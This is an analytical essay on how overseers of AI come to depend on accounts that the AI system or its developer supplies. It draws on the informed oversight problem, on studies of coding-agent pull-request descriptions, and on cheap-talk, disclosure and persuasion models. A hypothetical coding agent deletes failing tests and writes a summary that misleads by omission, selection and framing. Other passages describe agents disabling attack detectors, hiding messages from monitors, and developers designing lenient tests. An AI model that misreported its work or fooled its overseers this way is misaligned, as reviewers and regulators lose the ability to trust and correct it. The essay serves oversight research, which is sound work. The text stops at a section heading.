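# When the system under oversight supplies the overseer's understanding of it

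## How an overseer comes to depend on the party it oversees

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means judging, approving, correcting or stopping AI systems and the companies that build them. The overseer may be a human rater who scores a chatbot's answers, a safety team inside a company, an outside evaluator, a regulator or the general public. Overseers need to understand what they oversee, and much of their understanding comes from the overseen party, which is either an AI system or its developer. AI systems explain their own work, and developers design, run and publish tests of their own products. An overseer's beliefs are *supplied understanding* when they rest on material that the overseen party selected, wrote or designed. Legislators depend in the same way on lobbyists, regulators on industries, and auditors on the firms that pay them.

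In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat understanding as a precondition of oversight. To detect failures, an overseer has to know a system's inputs and outputs, its design, and how it responds to change. They also describe arrangements in which a person only approves what an automated process has already decided, which gives the process a "veneer" of human oversight. Understanding supplied by the system is a subtler problem, because the overseer does learn something from it.

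### A summary in the morning

A hypothetical company runs a booking website. One evening an engineer asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on its own, to make the site faster and get its automated tests passing. By morning the agent has changed 6,000 lines in 140 files and written a one-page summary. A second engineer must decide before lunch whether the changes go live. Reading all the code properly would take days, so she reads the summary and opens a few files.

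Suppose the agent deleted nine of the 412 tests because it could not make them pass. The other 403 pass. Of the five kinds of page it timed, three now load faster and two load slower. It also changed the site to keep customers logged in for 24 hours instead of 30 minutes, which saves the server some work but leaves accounts open on shared computers.

The crudest way to mislead the reviewer is a *false statement*, such as "All 412 tests pass." It is also the easiest to catch, because she can run the tests and count them. An *omission* leaves a matter out. If the agent writes "all tests pass" without mentioning deletions, the sentence is true of every test that still exists. In *selection*, the agent addresses the matter but reports only favourable cases, such as load times for the three faster kinds of page. *Framing* can keep every fact but uses categories, comparisons, thresholds and emphasis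 to support a preferred conclusion. For example, the agent might list the login change near the bottom under "Convenience", with the old figure in brackets and a remark that 24 hours is far less than the month some shopping sites allow.

A summary can mislead through omission, selection and framing without containing a lie. The reviewer could check every sentence against the code, find each one correct, and still approve a change that she would otherwise have refused. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to deceive her. A one-page summary of 6,000 lines has to leave out nearly all of them, so even a good summary omits and selects. A good summary keeps the details the reviewer would want to know, rather than the ones that make her likely to approve.

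Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined how well coding agents' descriptions of their changes match the code. They studied 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base, each with a written description) from five agents. They scored each description with a formula that compares its length, the file types it mentions and the kind of task it describes with the actual changes. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) badly mismatched the code, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They then sorted by hand 432 descriptions that matched their code only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were boilerplate or unfinished text.

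Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the rest, but the gap varied widely by agent. Copilot's mismatches were mostly claims of work not done (74.0%), and reviewers accepted 3.4% of its mismatched requests against 59.4% of its others. Cursor's most common fault was understating how much it had changed (52.8%), and reviewers accepted 67.7% of its mismatched requests against 73.3% of its others, a difference too small to be statistically significant. This pattern is what one would expect if people notice missing work and overlook unmentioned work, but the evidence is weak because Cursor had only 31 mismatched requests and the agents differ in other ways.

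Agents do not seem to describe their changes much worse than people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds slightly higher similarity in meaning between descriptions and code edits for agents than for humans (0.94 against 0.93 on one scale, 0.83 against 0.78 on another). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares 33,596 agent requests with 6,618 human ones. Agents described single steps better than people did (0.72 against 0.68), but they were slightly worse at describing the whole change (0.86 against 0.88), which is what the morning reviewer has to judge.

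All these data come from agents that predate 2026, and the methods are coarse. Gong and colleagues' formula missed nearly half of the mismatches that two of them had found by hand in a sample of 600. A similarity score would hardly change if a description of 6,000 lines of code changes left out nine deleted tests, and none of the three methods could detect how a description was framed. Outright misdescription looks fairly rare in these data, but how often accurate descriptions mislead is unknown.

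### From the system to the public

The reviewer is near the start of a chain that runs from the AI system to its developer, then to outside evaluators, regulators and the public.

An overseer's dependence on a system can begin during training, before anyone uses the system. Developers shape much of a system's behaviour by having people score or compare its outputs, often with the help of a second model that predicts their scores. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A rater scoring a piece of code may have little to judge by except the code and the system's own account of it. If confident accounts raise the score, training makes the system more likely to produce them.

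Once a system exists, the developer runs *evaluations*, tests of what the system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes or whether it lies under pressure. The developer usually publishes the main results in a *system card*, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, tests and known problems. Some developers also write a *risk report*, in which they argue that the risk from their models is acceptable. Because a risk report draws a conclusion from the findings, it leaves more room for framing than a system card, which mostly reports them.

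Outsiders know much less about a leading AI model than its developer does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers often do not disclose their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, or how their models did on internal evaluations. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they release. Outsiders cannot get around this by building their own copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, including security and intellectual property, but it leaves evaluators, regulators and journalists relying on what the company gives them.

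An omission can pass through every step of this chain without anyone lying. Suppose a developer's staff let an AI agent run a batch of safety tests, and the agent drops the ones that crashed. The staff put the pass rate in the system card. An evaluator reads the card and spends its limited time on the areas where the card shows weakness. A regulator cites the card and the evaluator's report, and a newspaper cites the regulator. The developer, evaluator, regulator and newspaper now agree, but their agreement depends on the agent's unreported decision to drop the crashed tests.

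The AI system and the company are separate suppliers under separate pressures. Training shapes what the system writes, while competition, law and reputation shape what the company publishes. A company can be entirely candid with its regulator and still pass on a false picture that it got from its own system. The regulator can also be misled when the system is honest, if the company publishes only its good results.

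Supplied understanding feels different from ignorance. A reviewer who has read nothing knows it and can withhold judgment, but one who has read a clear page believes, with some justification, that she knows what happened overnight. Supplied understanding also differs from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues note growing evidence of this habit among people who work with generative AI. The remedies they mention, such as periodic assessments of staff and "reliance drills", work on the user's attention, but an attentive reviewer can still be wrong about tests that no longer exist. Rules on gifts and conflicts of interest don't help either, because they guard against bribery, which changes an official's motives, while supplied understanding changes only her beliefs.

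### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this dependence that he called the informed oversight problem. It arises even when the overseer has enough time to review the work and is more capable than the party it oversees.

Arbital's article *Informed oversight* describes a weaker agent A that produces an action y and a stronger overseer B that gives the action a score B(y). A tries to get high scores. U(y) is how good the action actually is by B's own standards, and B wants its scores to lead A to do its best at maximising U. This works if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict any error in B's scoring. For every action available to A, A's expectation of the score must equal A's expectation of the true value, E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]. If this equality fails, A does better by choosing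 actions that B overrates.

Christiano's example was plagiarism. B asks A for an original work of art and has to judge whether the result is original. Suppose a middling original picture is worth 5 to B, a splendid original 9, and a copy 0. A submits a splendid picture that it has copied. B thinks there is a 10% chance that the picture is a copy, so B scores it at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A expects that score even though it knows the picture's true value is 0, and a middling original would have scored at most 5. B can lower the scores of all splendid pictures, but that also penalizes the originals. Greater intelligence gives B only limited help, because A needs to see only one picture to copy it, while B would have to search every picture that A might have seen.

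The argument from there to a general worry about oversight has four premises:

1. The agent knows relevant things that the overseer does not.
2. The overseer's approval follows the overseer's beliefs.
3. The agent is the cheapest source of the missing knowledge.
4. Training rewards the agent for approval, and for accuracy only where inaccuracy would cost it approval.

If all four hold, training favours accounts that raise approval, whether or not they leave the overseer better informed. "Knows" here can mean only that the information affects the agent's outputs. The premises don't require consciousness or malice.

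### How well the premises hold

An overseer who knows less than the system can still check its work if checking is easier than producing. A Sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that when a human can read a transcript of what a system did and tell directly whether something is wrong, the overseer has ground truth and can fix whatever she finds. This kind of checking fails once the system does things too complex for her to follow, with faults too subtle for her to catch.

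In the examples from Arbital, checking fails even for an overseer who is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent, A, solves a Sudoku and gives the overseer, B, only part of the solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions will not match A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to a valid solution. A could settle the matter by revealing the rest. Now suppose B asks for cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. If B cannot tell clean pictures from doctored ones, B has to score them all alike, and A has nothing further to reveal that would help. No short demonstration can establish that a picture is free of messages, although one can establish that it contains a message. A commenter on the article asks how to elicit the negative arguments. The overnight summary has the same problem. The agent can easily show that the home page got faster, but there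 is no short proof that nothing else got worse, and the agent is the party best placed to know of exceptions.

The gap does not arise with every system. Christiano's counterexample is linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, which probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't. He also thought that an overseer need not understand everything a system does, only the facts the system knows. *Towards formalizing universality* calls this standard ascription universality, which a question-answering system meets if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. It is still unclear whether any feasible overseer could meet that standard.

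Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written on AI alignment for many years, asked Christiano in a forum discussion why the overseer can't give a low score to any action whose rationale it does not understand. That would limit the agent to the overseer's own level, but Christiano planned for the overseer to keep improving, with each generation of AI systems helping people to oversee the next.

Christiano answered that some actions reliably turn out well although it is very hard to find out why, and that a lot of intelligent human behaviour may depend on such regularities. An overseer who forbids all such actions gives up their benefits. Waiting for a stronger overseer may not recover them, because by then the agent will have found still subtler actions. Elsewhere, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics.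 One can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and rule out a large range of things AI could do. Dai suggested that the overseer could see for itself that the action works. But then the standard becomes "well, it worked, didn't it?", and the agent may know why something that looks good isn't. Christiano gave the example of an AI that earns reward whenever its owner seems not to have suffered a network attack. It can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them.

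Dai also proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the idea itself. Christiano replied that people who devise a sophisticated plan normally understand why it works, unless they found it by luck or a very powerful search. Dai then pointed out that people also repeat what has worked before, so a human with a faulty attack detector could stumble on a setting that fools it and keep using it. He was right, so the problem is older than AI. Training an agent adds the powerful search that Christiano had set aside as an exception. It tries an enormous number of variations and keeps those that score well, which is an efficient way to find settings that fool a detector.

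The strict rule works. The reviewer at the booking company could refuse every change she cannot follow line by line, but she would lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save. That may be worthwhile where mistakes are very serious, but the rule will be hard to keep when competitors accept a looser one.

Whether the agent is the quickest source depends on the question. The reviewer can find out how many tests exist in a few minutes without help. To learn why nine of them disappeared, she can read a sentence from the agent or spend hours reconstructing its reasoning. She doesn't have to take the agent's answer on trust, since she can check a small part of it. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* builds on this idea by proposing that if the overseer rarely detects concealment, the penalty should be correspondingly large. If concealment gains the agent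 one point and the overseer catches one case in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed a thousand points. Saunders states two assumptions: the overseer must be able to specify a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and the agent must correctly model the unusual reward scheme. The second assumption looks doubtful for a system that learns by trial and error, because it would hardly ever encounter the penalty.

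The remaining premise is that training rewards approval. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding explanations as well. The agent would choose an action and an explanation together to maximise the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders points out that these two parts of the reward conflict when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. The agent will then tend either to withhold the explanation or to pick actions that are easy to explain but not especially good. At the booking company, an agent trained this way would write freely about caching and not mention the tests, or it would favour tidy changes that are easy to explain.

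Saunders's fix is an overseer that learns over time. It scores each action before reading that action's explanation, but uses what it learned from all earlier explanations, and it rewards an explanation only for information that is new to it. If the agent finds a bad action that looks good, its best move is to present the action and explain the trick, earning a reward for each. The trick won't earn a reward again, because the overseer now recognises it. Since training treats each action as a separate episode, the agent gains nothing by saving a trick for later.

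The scheme is elegant but has limitations, most of which Saunders lists. The agent gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. An agent may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy well before it can explain it, and until then nobody can detect the problem. Explanations help only if they generalise to similar cases. The scheme also assumes that the overseer can recognise a true explanation, which is a strong assumption given that experiments have found models giving reasons that were not the ones behind their answers.

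Each of the four premises describes a default that somebody can change by doing the work of checking, giving up the benefits of actions that nobody understands, or using a more difficult kind of training. The argument is strongest when the overseer is short of time and the agent's account is the only one available.

### The politician and the lobbyist

In the forum discussion, one participant asked Dai to imagine an agent that searches through all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal and also looks good to the overseer "with some normal explanation". The agent then outputs the plan and the explanation together. Giving confusing actions low scores does not stop the agent, because the plan isn't confusing, and demanding an explanation doesn't either, because the agent has already supplied one. The participant suggested lobbying and spy films as real-life analogues.

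Dai objected that continued training should gradually remove such an agent's malicious goal, because a similar agent that cared slightly less about that goal and slightly more about looking good would score higher. The other participant agreed in theory but replied that in practice reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in question, does not reliably find the highest-scoring agent. Dai also thought that too much optimisation for looking good would be unsafe even without a malicious goal, because it would favour behaviour that exploits flaws in the overseer's judgement.

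He also objected to the analogy, because a politician knows fewer details than the lobbyist and has less time to think about the issue, while the overseer in Christiano's scheme sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The other participant conceded the difference but said the worry came mainly from the lack of any positive account of why things would go well.

Dai's point is a good one for the idealised problem, but it does not carry over to ordinary practice. The engineer who has a page to read and must decide by lunch has seen a fraction of what the agent processed and had a fraction of the time to think about it. A regulator with a system card is worse off still. Both are much closer to the politician than to Christiano's overseer B.

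Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, models a politician who would like to rely on what a lobbyist knows without the effort of verifying it. If the politician never tries to verify, the lobbyist has no incentive to be truthful. The possibility of a check can therefore encourage truthfulness even when nobody carries one out. This effect is less certain with an AI agent. A lobbyist adjusts to the risk of exposure unprompted, whereas the agent's later summaries may not improve at all unless somebody feeds the results of the reviewer's spot checks back into its training.

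## When a report from an interested party can be believed

A report that nobody can check can still be informative if its author wants roughly what the overseer wants. Economists have worked out how much such a report can convey, and what changes when the author holds evidence that the overseer can verify or designs the test that produces the evidence.

### Claims that nobody can check

A message is *cheap talk* if sending it does not itself make the sender worse off and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Suppose a developer knows its AI system's reliability, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator decides how much freedom to give the system, also from 0 to 1, and wants that amount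 to equal θ. The developer wants slightly more, θ + b, but not unlimited freedom, because an accident would hurt it too. Both parties know the developer's bias, b, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the regulator's decision and that party's ideal.

If b is 0.1 and the regulator takes reports at face value, a developer with reliability 0.5 will report 0.6 and get exactly what it wants. A regulator who expects this will subtract 0.1, the developer will then add 0.2, and so on, so the regulator cannot rely on exact figures.

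Vaguer messages can. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other when reliability reaches some value t. After "low", the regulator's best decision is the midpoint of the range from 0 to t, which is t/2. After "high", it is (1 + t)/2. A developer whose reliability is exactly t must find the two decisions equally good, or developers near t would change their message. Its ideal, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

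t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2, so t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" comes at 0.3, and the decision is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer with reliability 0.25 wants a decision of 0.35. It says "low", even though nobody could catch it saying "high", because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

For a range of length ℓ, the regulator's expected squared error is ℓ²/12. The developer says "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, so the overall error is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031. With no message it would be 1/12, or 0.083, so the report removes more than 60% of the error even though the developer is biased. The unfavorable report is also more precise than the favorable one, since "low" covers 0.3 of the scale and "high" covers 0.7.

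*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the calculation for any number of messages. The same indifference condition applies at every boundary, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest range has length ℓ, N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so at most two ranges are possible.

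| Developer's bias, b | Most messages possible | Regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

A message that every developer sends conveys nothing. At b = 0.25 the formula puts the split at zero, so the "low" range vanishes. A developer with a completely unreliable system wants a decision of 0.25. It gets 0 if it admits the truth and 0.5 if it sends the same message as everyone else, and these are equally far from 0.25. With any larger bias, it prefers to send the same message as everyone else.

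The figure of 0.25 depends on the bounded, uniform scale. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions*, prove that when a quantity follows a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, any number of messages is possible whatever the bias. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such partitions exist. They repaired the proof, and the theorem is correct.

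Cheap talk can also fail when the bias is small. If the regulator ignores every message, the developer has no reason to send meaningful ones, and if the messages are meaningless, the regulator is right to ignore them. Jain and Roy think the most informative outcome is more natural, because both sides prefer it. The developer's expected loss is the regulator's plus b², which comes to 0.041 in the example with b = 0.1. If the developer could bind itself to report the exact truth, its loss would be 0.01. The extra loss comes from its lack of credibility, which gives it a reason to welcome checks.

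A party's bias can also change with circumstances. Jain and Roy consider a regional manager who advises headquarters on how far to expand and whose desire to expand grows with demand. In their main example, the manager could credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after news of weak demand, and none after news of strong demand. If AI developers want more leniency when the market is booming, their unsupported assurances will be least credible then.

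Many oversight decisions also offer only two options rather than a scale. The reviewer at the booking company either lets the changes go live or doesn't. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions. A developer that wants approval whether or not its system is safe will say whatever gets approval, so the overseer can't use what it says to tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

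Comparisons may still be informative. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as is the value of buying nothing. Only the seller knows what the goods are worth. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer can believe the seller, who earns the same from either sale. By the same logic, a reviewer might learn more by asking an agent which of two changes is riskier than by asking whether both are safe. Wolitzky has doubts about how robust the seller example is, since even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

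### Evidence that a party can hide but not fake

A developer can often offer evidence as well as its word. In models of *verifiable disclosure*, a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. This approach, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), has a surprisingly optimistic central result.

Suppose a developer has run a standard safety test whose possible scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, all equally likely. The regulator can verify any score the developer publishes, and gives the system freedom in proportion to the score it expects. The developer simply wants as much freedom as possible. With a conflict that severe, its unsupported word would be worthless. But consider what happens to its silence:

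1. If no developer published, the regulator would expect the average score, 60. Developers with 80 or 100 would do better by publishing.
2. Once they publish, silence points to 20, 40 or 60, which average 40. The developer with 60 now does better by publishing.
3. The remaining silent scores are 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes.
4. Only a developer with 20 is still silent, and its silence gives its score away.

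Economists call this *unravelling*. The regulator learns every score, even without the power to compel disclosure, because each developer wants to avoid being taken for one with a worse score. This works only if the regulator knows that the score exists and what the developer wants, publication costs nothing, and the regulator draws the right conclusion from silence. In 1986, Milgrom and Roberts stressed how much a receiver has to know when dealing with a single interested party, and showed that hearing from parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce how much the receiver needs to know.

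In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) finds that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

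The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test and cannot prove that it didn't. Developers with scores of 60 or more still publish, while those with 20 or 40 keep quiet. Among 100 developers, 50 have no score and would average 60 if tested, and 20 are hiding scores that average 30. The regulator should therefore expect a score of (50 × 60 + 20 × 30)/70, or about 51, from a silent developer. A developer with a score of 40 would look worse if it published, so the unravelling stops.

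A little doubt about whether a developer has run the test is enough to protect the worst systems. If 90% of developers have run it, a developer that scored 40 will publish, but one that scored 20 can stay silent along with the untested developers, and the regulator will rate it at about 34. The regulator's ratings are right on average but wrong for nearly every silent developer. It overrates those hiding bad scores and underrates those with no score, so the concealment also harms honest developers.

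The reviewer at the booking company faces this problem with page speeds. The agent's summary mentions three kinds of page that got faster. If she knows that it timed five, she should suspect that the other two didn't. If she doesn't know how many it timed, she can't tell whether it left out bad results or never timed the other pages. A log of every test run, which the agent cannot edit, would help her more than a longer summary.

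Penalties for concealment can make disclosure less likely. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if they find out after the sale that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value. He discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of being caught rises, likely because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller is silent about it. A fine paid to the state would not compensate buyers, so the effect of a penalty can depend on who receives it, and the result may not carry over to regulators. It is still a reason for caution about proposals like Saunders's, which use large penalties to make up for rare detection.

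Unravelling also fails if the overseer trusts too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information before receivers acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

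In the example of the five test scores, suppose that every developer has been tested but the regulator treats silence as a score of 50. The developers with 20 and 40 stay silent. Their true average is 30, so the regulator overrates them by an average of 20 points, and neither has a reason to disclose its score. Unlike a regulator who is unsure whether a test took place, this one is wrong on average, and more scepticism would correct the error. The result of Jin and colleagues suggests that overseers could learn such scepticism from experience, but they rarely get regular feedback on what they weren't told and may find out only when something goes wrong.

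*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from claims that can't be checked to evidence that can't be faked, and real reports often fall somewhere in between. A developer that publishes a false test score may be penalized in court or lose its reputation. An AI agent faces no such consequences unless its training imposes them.

### When the overseen party designs the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why full disclosure of all results can be inadequate for an overseer. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, and the law requires him to report its full outcome. The judge is perfectly rational. She knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but she still convicts 60% of defendants.

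The example also applies to safety approval. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI systems are safe, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows which. The regulator approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer always wants approval. It chooses the test, tells the regulator exactly how the test works, and reports the result truthfully.

With no test, the regulator rejects everything, since 30% is below 50%. With a perfect test it approves the 30 safe systems. The developer can do better with a test that every safe system passes and some unsafe ones pass too. Let x be the share of unsafe systems that pass. Among the systems that pass, the probability of being safe is

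0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The developer wants x, the share of unsafe systems that pass, to be as large as possible while at least half of the systems that pass are safe. This gives x = 3/7, so all 30 safe systems pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The regulator approves all 60, half of which are unsafe.

The regulator knows the false-pass rate and correctly concludes that a system that passes is 50% likely to be safe. But the test doesn't help it make more correct decisions. If it rejected every system, it would be right about 70 of the 100. With the developer's test, it correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70. A perfect test would have made it right about all 100.

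In an optimal test of this kind, every system that fails is unsafe, but a pass raises the regulator's confidence only to the point of indifference between approving the system and rejecting it. Such a test can look strict because it fails 40 systems out of 100, and an overseer who looked only at those failures would find nothing wrong with it.

A regulator that cannot design the test can still demand more confidence before approving a system. If it demands 90% confidence and sticks to that, the developer's best test passes the 30 safe systems and only about three unsafe ones. The number of correct decisions rises from 70 to about 97. Sticking to 90% is hard, because a regulator that cares equally about wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections will be tempted to approve a system that is 60% likely to be safe. If developers expect it to give in, they have no reason to design better tests.

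The developer's incentives also depend on what the regulator would do without a test. If the regulator already thought such systems 60% likely to be safe, it would approve untested ones, and the developer would do best with no test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a test result. Wolitzky remarks that it is often inappropriate to assume this sort of commitment. Suppose the regulator believes that each system takes the test once, but the developer secretly retests every system that fails. Suppose also that an unsafe system has the same, independent chance of passing on each try. With two tries, it has a 33/49 chance of passing, so about 47 of the 70 unsafe systems pass. The regulator approves 77 systems, of which 61% are unsafe. It would have rejected them all if it had known about the second tries.

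### One decision under different rules

How much the developer controls the regulator's information makes a large difference, even when nothing else changes. In each row below, 30 of 100 systems are safe, the regulator approves a system only if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe, and the developer wants every system approved. The middle row assumes that the developer has conclusive evidence about whether each system is safe and that the regulator knows this.

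| What the developer can do | Systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Correct decisions | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make claims that nobody can check | 0 | 0 | 70 | How far its interests differ from the regulator's |
| Publish or withhold evidence it cannot fake | 30 | 0 | 100 | Whether the regulator can check the evidence and knows that it exists |
| Design the test, then report every result | 60 | 30 | 70 | Who designs the test |

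Being able to check results therefore isn't enough. A regulator that verifies every score on a test the developer chose may make no better decisions than one that hears only promises, and it approves far more unsafe systems.

Whether a developer gains by hiding bad results also depends on the burden of proof. When most systems are unsafe, as in the table, the regulator rejects any system whose developer stays silent, so hiding bad results achieves nothing. Now suppose 70 of 100 systems are safe, and developers have conclusive evidence about half of the safe ones and half of the unsafe ones. The developers with good results publish them. Of the other 65 systems, 50 are untested (35 safe and 15 unsafe), and their developers know the remaining 15 are unsafe. A silent developer's system is 54% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 100. Overseers who normally approve, like an engineer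 who usually accepts the agent's overnight work, therefore lose the most from hidden results.

### How far the models apply to AI systems

An AI company resembles the senders in these models fairly well because it has a lasting interest in approval and its staff can anticipate how a regulator will read a report. But an AI system may have no stable goal. It might overstate its success on one task and understate it on another, depending on how a user words the request. The regulator in the cheap-talk example knows the developer's bias and can correct for it when interpreting "high". A reviewer can't do this without knowing the size and direction of an agent's bias.

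Training that rewards confident accounts can still give a system something like a bias. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, a sender and receiver who repeatedly adjust to each other will converge on the cheap-talk equilibrium, so neither has to work it out in advance. This makes the models more relevant to AI, though the comparison is loose because a system usually adjusts to its raters during training and then reports to somebody else.

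Many errors in AI reports may not be strategic. The most common fault that Gong and colleagues found by hand was a claim of changes the agent had not made. Such a claim is unlikely to win approval from anyone who looks at the code, so it seems more like a mistake than an attempt to persuade. Random error can be just as harmful as bias. On the reliability scale, an unbiased report that typically misses the truth by 0.18 leaves the overseer with an expected squared error of about 0.03, as much as the strategic developer with a bias of 0.1. The two problems need different remedies, because averaging several independent reports reduces random error but not a bias they share.

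Unintended omissions also weaken the rule that silence means bad news. A short summary must leave out most of the code, so the reviewer can't assume the worst about every line it doesn't mention. She can make silence more informative by asking narrow questions, such as which tests the agent deleted. If the agent's answer leaves out the nine deleted tests, the answer is false, and a false statement is easier to catch than an omission from a summary.

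An overseer can test an AI system's reporting more extensively than a human adviser's. She can give an agent a thousand jobs whose flaws she already knows and measure how often its summaries mention them. As long as the model and its instructions stay fixed, the results are evidence of its reporting habits, so she doesn't have to infer them from its motives. The results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test and the known flaws resemble the ones that matter. If the developer chooses the flaws, it is again designing the test of its own system.

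## Lobbying as free information and labour for legislators

In the models of reports and tests, the informed party tries to change what the decision-maker believes. Lobbyists are paid to inform decision-makers, but they spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, bringing them research and drafts of amendments and speeches.

In his 1982 book *Beyond Agenda Setting*, the communication scholar Oscar Gandy called such gifts *information subsidies*: ready-made information or analysis that somebody gives free or cheaply to a person who would otherwise have to produce it. For example, a journalist can turn a press release into a story in an hour, while a story that nobody has prepared for her might take a week. The company that wrote the release has made one story much quicker to write than the others, without paying her and perhaps without changing her views.

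### Why lobbyists help their friends

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, built a theory of lobbying on this idea because the two leading explanations, vote buying and persuasion, fitted the evidence badly. If lobbyists were buying votes, the price was implausibly low. By one estimate they cite, farm groups won votes on a 1985 bill by raising their campaign contributions by only $180. Vote buying also doesn't explain why legislators welcome research groups that have no money to give. Persuasion doesn't explain why lobbyists focus on their strongest supporters rather than undecided legislators, or why they hand over long reports when a brief message would be enough to settle a yes-or-no vote.

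In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator wants progress on several issues but has limited staff time. Suppose her staff have 100 hours a month, with 30 going to clean air and 70 to everything else. A lobbyist then writes a clean-air speech that she was going to give anyway, which saves her staff ten hours. She divides those hours in the same proportion, so the lobbyist's work adds three hours for clean air and seven for issues he doesn't care about.

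He does better with a matching grant of one hour of his own work for every hour her staff spend on clean air. Her 30 hours now produce 60 hours of work. She may also move staff from other issues, even though her opinions haven't changed, because an hour on clean air now achieves twice as much. If she is fairly willing to trade progress on one issue for progress on another (an elasticity of substitution of 2), she will give clean air 46 hours, which produce 92 hours of work, and the time for everything else will fall from 70 hours to 54.

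Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is closer to real lobbying, because lobbyists have to work through a legislator's office. Only she can offer an amendment or question a witness. In their model, lobbyists favour strong allies because those legislators put more of any help into the shared cause. Helping an opponent would be self-defeating, and a lobbyist cannot take hours away from her. Hall and Deardorff still expect persuasion when a legislator's views are weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but think these conditions seldom coincide. De Figueiredo and Richter's review *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2013) reports slightly more mixed evidence, with lobbyists approaching both allies and legislators near the middle, but not firm opponents.

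This kind of influence is hard to object to in any single case, because the legislator is working on something she believes in, with help from someone who shares her aim. Hall and Deardorff write that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Any harm falls on the issues that nobody subsidises.

### Subsidies to legislators who oversee an agency

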